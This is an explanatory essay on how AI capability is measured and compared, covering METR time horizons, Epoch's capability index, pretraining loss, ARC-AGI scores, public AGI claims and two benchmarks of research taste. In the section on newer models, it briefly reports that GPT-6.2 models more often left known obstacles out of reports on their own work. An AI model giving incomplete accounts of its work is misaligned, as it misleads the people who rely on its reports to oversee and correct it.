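- P is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the task's length for people.
- h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.
- α is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses.

If h is one hour and α is 0.8, the model should complete 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 11 minutes or less, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

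The forum post *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR has since cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time for recent models from about seven months to about 3.5, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus reported that the longest published horizon by May 2026 was about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Mythos, and stressed that this figure is for 50% success and only for software.

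Lewis's best example compares two earlier versions of Claude. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of 719 minutes. If horizons measure amounts of capability, this gain of 426 minutes in ten weeks was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The table compares that step with the progress since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes.

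| Measure | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (32 months) | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (10 weeks) | Second gain as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon in minutes | +289 | +426 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| ECI points | +23.8 | +5.0 | 21% |

Counting doublings gives nearly the same answer as the ECI. This supports Lewis's view that the two famous charts, one curving steeply upwards and the other almost straight, show the same progress on different axes.

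Lewis prefers to measure progress in doublings rather than minutes because a task's difficulty seems to multiply the time that people need. A question that takes a doctoral student an hour might take someone else weeks. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in time horizons may reflect steady growth in ability. Lewis concedes that his Opus 4.6 example is partly unfair, because the model was above the trend and its gain at an 80% success rate was only about 40% of all earlier progress.

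METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Five hours would be almost no improvement on Opus 4.5.

Doublings of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

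Comparing a model's time horizon with a person's is even more misleading. The people METR hired had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours by the same definition, partly because some gave up and nobody was given more than eight hours. Mythos's 16-hour horizon would therefore make it more than ten times as good as they were. That ratio is a poor guide to ordinary work, since METR's tasks are tidy and easy to check. In another experiment, listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

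*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its test set and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

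### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Whether AI is accelerating depends on how much scores rise each year, which a ranking can't show. Epoch AI has made the most careful case that it is accelerating. It estimated that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between the two rates. The 14 points a year mentioned earlier comes from a later estimate and applies only to models trained to reason. For models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year.

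*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early scores on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On the ECI, METR's horizons (counted in doublings) and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, but WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data.

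Lewis offers another explanation, that the three measures share a flaw. The ECI benchmarks released since 2024 separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so steady progress could look faster on them. METR's set then joined short tasks to longer ones, and its scores started rising faster at about the point where the short tasks ran out. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join, and its trend is straight. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the newer benchmarks are sharper and the index correctly adjusts for that.

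A gradual acceleration may be only an effect of the scale, because renumbering an axis smoothly can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line. But smooth renumbering can't remove a sharp bend, since a speed that doubles overnight on one scale also doubles overnight on the renumbered one. A sharp bend in 2024 would therefore be real unless the axis itself bends in the same place, as Lewis suspects. The data don't show how sharp the change was, since Epoch's range for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024 and several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as a sharp bend.

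Developers changed their training methods in 2024, which is an independent reason to expect a real acceleration. But Epoch limits the claim because its three measures that show acceleration are largely mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 a very different measure showed an acceleration at a different time. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text (a "token") in a huge collection. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's record of how well its models do this on its own computer code, which it kept out of their training data. The measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

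loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37% on the right token. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%, and a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

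Loss measures prediction on a ratio scale, where zero means that the model predicts every token with certainty. Nobody expects a model to reach zero, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0, only about a sixth. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. So "seven times faster" is a sound claim about loss, but there is no way to convert it into a claim about capability.

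The measures can even give different rankings. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on his company's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
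| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but the second-lowest index score. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks and can greatly improve a model without changing its loss.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the record that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. The new figures therefore don't test the 2024 acceleration that Epoch reported, which happened in stages that loss doesn't measure. They are evidence of another acceleration two years later, although Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact.

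### Forecasts that need only order

The answer to "Will an AI outscore the median adult on this test by 2028?" depends only on which score is higher. To guess the date by extending a trend, a forecaster also needs a scale on which past progress has been regular, but equal steps on it needn't represent equal gains in capability. For example, a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 3.3 doublings from the 16 hours of May 2026. Reaching it would take about a year if horizons double every 3.5 months and nearly two years if they double every seven. Epoch's trend puts the best ECI score at about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, and anyone using the same version of the index can check that forecast.

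The choice of curve can still make such a forecast badly wrong. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and estimated that growth had already passed its fastest point. Opus 4.6 and Mythos then had far longer time horizons than any earlier model.

Claims that AI is hitting a wall, or improving twice as fast as before, require a score that shows how far ahead one system is, not only which is ahead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that a METR study of Anthropic, published in November, concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That conclusion relies partly on the ECI, so "twice" means twice as many index points in the same time, and the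 real speed-up could be larger or smaller.

Even without a perfect scale, we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger. Lewis points out that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is plainly much larger than the first, although democracy has no unit. Similarly, few people would dispute that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Such comparisons let us call one advance large and another small, but they don't let us calculate a rate of progress.

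For anything more exact, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions whose answers have their own units, such as how many security incidents involve AI or how much customers will pay for a better model. It is hard to say whether it would matter if the ECI reached 300, but a doubling of unemployment clearly would.

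## Whether verdicts survive the next model release

A claim that one system outscores another requires only a ranking, but it still applies to a particular date, and developers now replace their models several times a year. Gemini's jaggedness index fell by more than a third from one version to the next, and the AGI score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

How quickly a verdict goes out of date depends on what it claims. "AI cannot do X" covers every existing model, and usually the next few, so one success refutes it. "Model A beats model B overall" compares two particular systems, so a third can't make it false, though it may make it uninteresting. "AI is below humans overall" is about whichever system is best at the moment. It also depends on the choice of tasks, weights and reference group, so it can change when the systems or those choices change.

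### Claims about what AI cannot do

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

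"It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. So the prediction was already wrong when the institute first used the test. (The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that these models could break into any company they liked.)

The ARC puzzles provide a longer record, because their designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. The launch dates of the last two versions come from ARC Prize's blog, and most of the human results for the first two come from its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

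| Version | Launched | Human results | AI results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 2019 | 97% and 98% for two testers; 64% on average in a much larger study | 75% for Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | March 2025 | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 24% for the best contest entry, November 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | March 2026 | At least two testers finished each game | 0.5% at launch; 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

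The human baseline means something different in each row. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the two testers on ARC-AGI-1 but above the average person in the larger study. On ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle and only two had to solve it, so the human score of 100% is a group's combined result, as it is for ARC-AGI-3.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI score dropped to almost zero, although no model had got worse. ARC Prize wants each version to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it picks tasks that models still fail. A low score at launch shows that the designers found such tasks, which is weak evidence about how capable the models are overall.

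The claim that frontier models couldn't play ARC-AGI-3's games held for about four months. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% at launch. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with 62.7%.

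A "cannot" claim can also fail without a new model. OpenAI's staff wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple two-dimensional puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to ARC Prize's standard software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the same model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

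GPT-6 Astra's scores also depended on its reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran it at six levels.

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

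A tester who had tried the model only at low effort with notes would have concluded that it failed at most of the games. A model that fails at a task under one setup may still succeed under another, and one success is enough to show that it can do the task.

Even 62.7% may be a better result than it looks, because the scoring compares moves with those of people who finished each level. Someone who gives up early therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games. If the private games are about as hard for people, Astra beat the average tester under either setup. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but others can check the logs.

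### The same people a few months apart

In spring 2026 Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected to have it within a couple of years, R&D World reported. He thought its abilities would still be uneven, but that it would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. About five months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

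He was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected AI to cross most people's threshold for AGI at some point, and added, "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He said OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't turned out that way.

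It is hard to tell how much of the move from 70–80% to "there" came from better models and how much from a different standard. In the spring Brockman was talking about computer tasks, but in September the press quoted OpenAI's broader definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Brockman still singled out Astra's skill at operating a computer, so the two standards have something in common.

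Jensen Huang announced AGI twice. In March he said that we had achieved it, and on 6 September he wrote that it "has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot pointed out that he had cited the popularity of AI agents in March. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra.

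Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to develop the definition behind GPT-5's 57% score, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks some of those tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The complaint about switching standards is fair, but it doesn't supply the definition that Huang left out.

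Since neither Huang nor Brockman had named a test, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. The Society cited evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Its list also includes tests that nobody can give to a model that works only through a computer, such as robotics, driving and the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra's own results ranged from 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so the comparison can't settle whether Huang was right.

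Ethan Mollick has kept using the term "Jagged AGI", but its meaning has changed. In April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could count as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in many areas, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them. Nineteen months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave a definition: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met it, and called that model Jagged AGI too.

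Mollick based this on several projects. The model turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console without any public instructions to work from, and wrote six games for it on the first try. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month, the model read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

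The third project was a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems on the reading list without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but it found none of them itself.

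In 2025, the gaps Mollick described were mostly errors, which other people could confirm. Whether a website is joyless is a matter of opinion, and he wasn't always sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions. As the remaining gaps become harder to score, it becomes harder to show that a new release has closed them.

### Two tests of research taste

If people still lead in taste and judgement, that lead should be measurable. Two groups published attempts to measure it, in August and October 2026. Both looked at AI research, and their results seem to conflict.

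In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An older Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the answer key 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance (50%), although both were among the best models on other tests.

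Each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5's 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If 20 models all guessed, there is a better than even chance that at least one would reach 55. But Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those belong to the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence for one cause, that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

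*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research. A model gets a problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, and designs successive experiments to solve it. It doesn't write the code. A second AI agent, the same one for every participant, runs each experiment and reports the result. Everyone gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a type of Nvidia chip, and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each of the eight problems as the baseline.

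They measure taste by how much computing a participant needs:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs ÷ computing the model needs, to reach the same score

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it could typically match 40 hours of expert work with about 17 hours of computing. Each run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

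| | TASTE | TasteVal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose between two written proposals | Design a series of experiments and learn from them |
| Feedback during the task | None | A score after each successful experiment |
| Standard of success | Experienced researchers' preferences | How well the finished solution works |
| Human result | 77% agreement | Best expert attempt at each problem, set at 1 |
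| Best model | Fable 5, 60% | Opus 5.5, 2.3 |

The results are compatible, because a model that can produce excellent work through repeated testing and revision may still be poor at judging which of two proposals people will prefer. The tests also define success differently. The TASTE researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time before their discussions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model that disagrees with the answer key could occasionally be right.

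In an extra experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the feedback on four of the problems by hiding the scoring method and the scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so it went from slightly ahead of the experts to about half as efficient as they were. The second figure is a pessimistic estimate because the experts had seen their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. But the drop fits the idea that models' experimental skill depends partly on being able to check their progress, which a choice between two proposals doesn't allow.

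TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to check, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim to measure the choice of which problems are worth solving. The models also had weaknesses in the skills that TasteVal does measure. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model solutions they classified, but they found none in the experts' solutions either.

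### Newer models and narrow leads

A company's newest model is often not better than its predecessor in every respect, though people often assume it is. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, but Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds a few regressions in OpenAI's own safety tests. The new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and scores on one group of biology tests slipped slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra can still be more capable overall, but ranking the models this way requires deciding how much weight to give each measure.

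Some new models score almost the same as older ones on a given test. In May 2026 Pearl, which sells AI services backed by human professionals, scored 25 models on about 510 questions in business, health, law, pets and technology. Pearl's *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026) put GPT-5.5 first with 72.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 72.5%, GPT-5.1 with 72.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 71.9%. The gap between the first two is about one question. On a test of this length, luck in the choice of questions could move any of these scores by about 4 points, so their order means very little.

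Pearl concluded that the best models had converged below expert level, but didn't report how often two professionals would agree. TASTE's researchers agreed with their own answer key only 77% of the time, so 73% on questions of judgement might be close to what a second expert would score.

Overlapping error ranges don't necessarily mean a tie, though many people read them that way. On the seven TasteVal problems that both models attempted, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 (range 1.16 to 4.29) and Fable 5.1 had one of 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81). We can be fairly confident that Opus 5.5 beat the experts, because its whole range is above 1, but we can't tell from the ranges whether it beat Fable 5.1.

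Suppose model A's multipliers on four problems are 0.5, 1, 2 and 8, while model B's are 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 6.4. The problems differ so much that both models have very wide ranges, which overlap almost completely, yet A is 25% better on every problem. The useful number is the ratio between the two models on the same problem, along with its uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their errors are highly correlated across models in this way. When they compared two versions of Opus 5.0 directly, the one they forced to think longer was 1.38 times as efficient, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so they couldn't tell whether the extra thinking had helped.

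A lead of a fraction of a point on the ECI could also reverse without either model changing. Epoch AI refits the index to all its data whenever results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if it has taken no new tests.

A wide lead is more reliable than a narrow one, but it doesn't necessarily last longer. Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was almost four times the previous record, yet it lost first place within about two months.

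### What a verdict has to state

A reader can check a verdict later only if they know the model version, setup, date, tasks and reference group. Three verdicts from the autumn of 2026 vary widely in how much of this information they include.

| Detail | Huang | Mollick | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum reasoning effort |
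| Setup | Not stated | Written requests, with feedback on some projects | Fixed coding agent, 40 hours on one chip |
| Date | September | November | October |
| Tasks | Not stated | Most intellectual tasks on a computer, judged from several projects | Seven AI research problems |
| Reference group | Not stated | Most human experts | Best of the experts who tried each problem |

Readers could dispute Mollick's verdict by giving Fable 5.2 other projects and comparing the results with an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn's is the only one of the three verdicts that a later test could contradict with a number.

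The date matters most for claims about how far ahead a model is. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, "2.3 times as efficient as the experts" will be badly out of date by the spring of 2027, and so will any projected date for AI overtaking people that relied on it. When they ignored computing and measured only the quality of the final solutions, they found a much slower doubling, every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The claim that models are pulling away from human researchers is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

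Keeping the setup identical doesn't always make a later test fair. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the detailed instructions OpenAI had written to help earlier models now make Astra perform worse. Testers who reuse old instructions could therefore underestimate a new model, but if they write new ones, they change both the model and its instructions at once. ARC Prize reports two scores, which lets readers see both effects.

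Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret because future models could be trained on them if they were released. Outsiders who want to know how the next model compares with the 24 experts have to ask Jaffe and Sherburn to test it.

Sceptics' verdicts need the same details. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He names the model and the reference group but not the tasks. Because people can search through an unlimited supply of tasks, he will probably turn out to be right about Astra, and perhaps about several later models. His claim would be much more informative if he listed 20 such tasks before anyone tried them on the model, then reported how many it failed.
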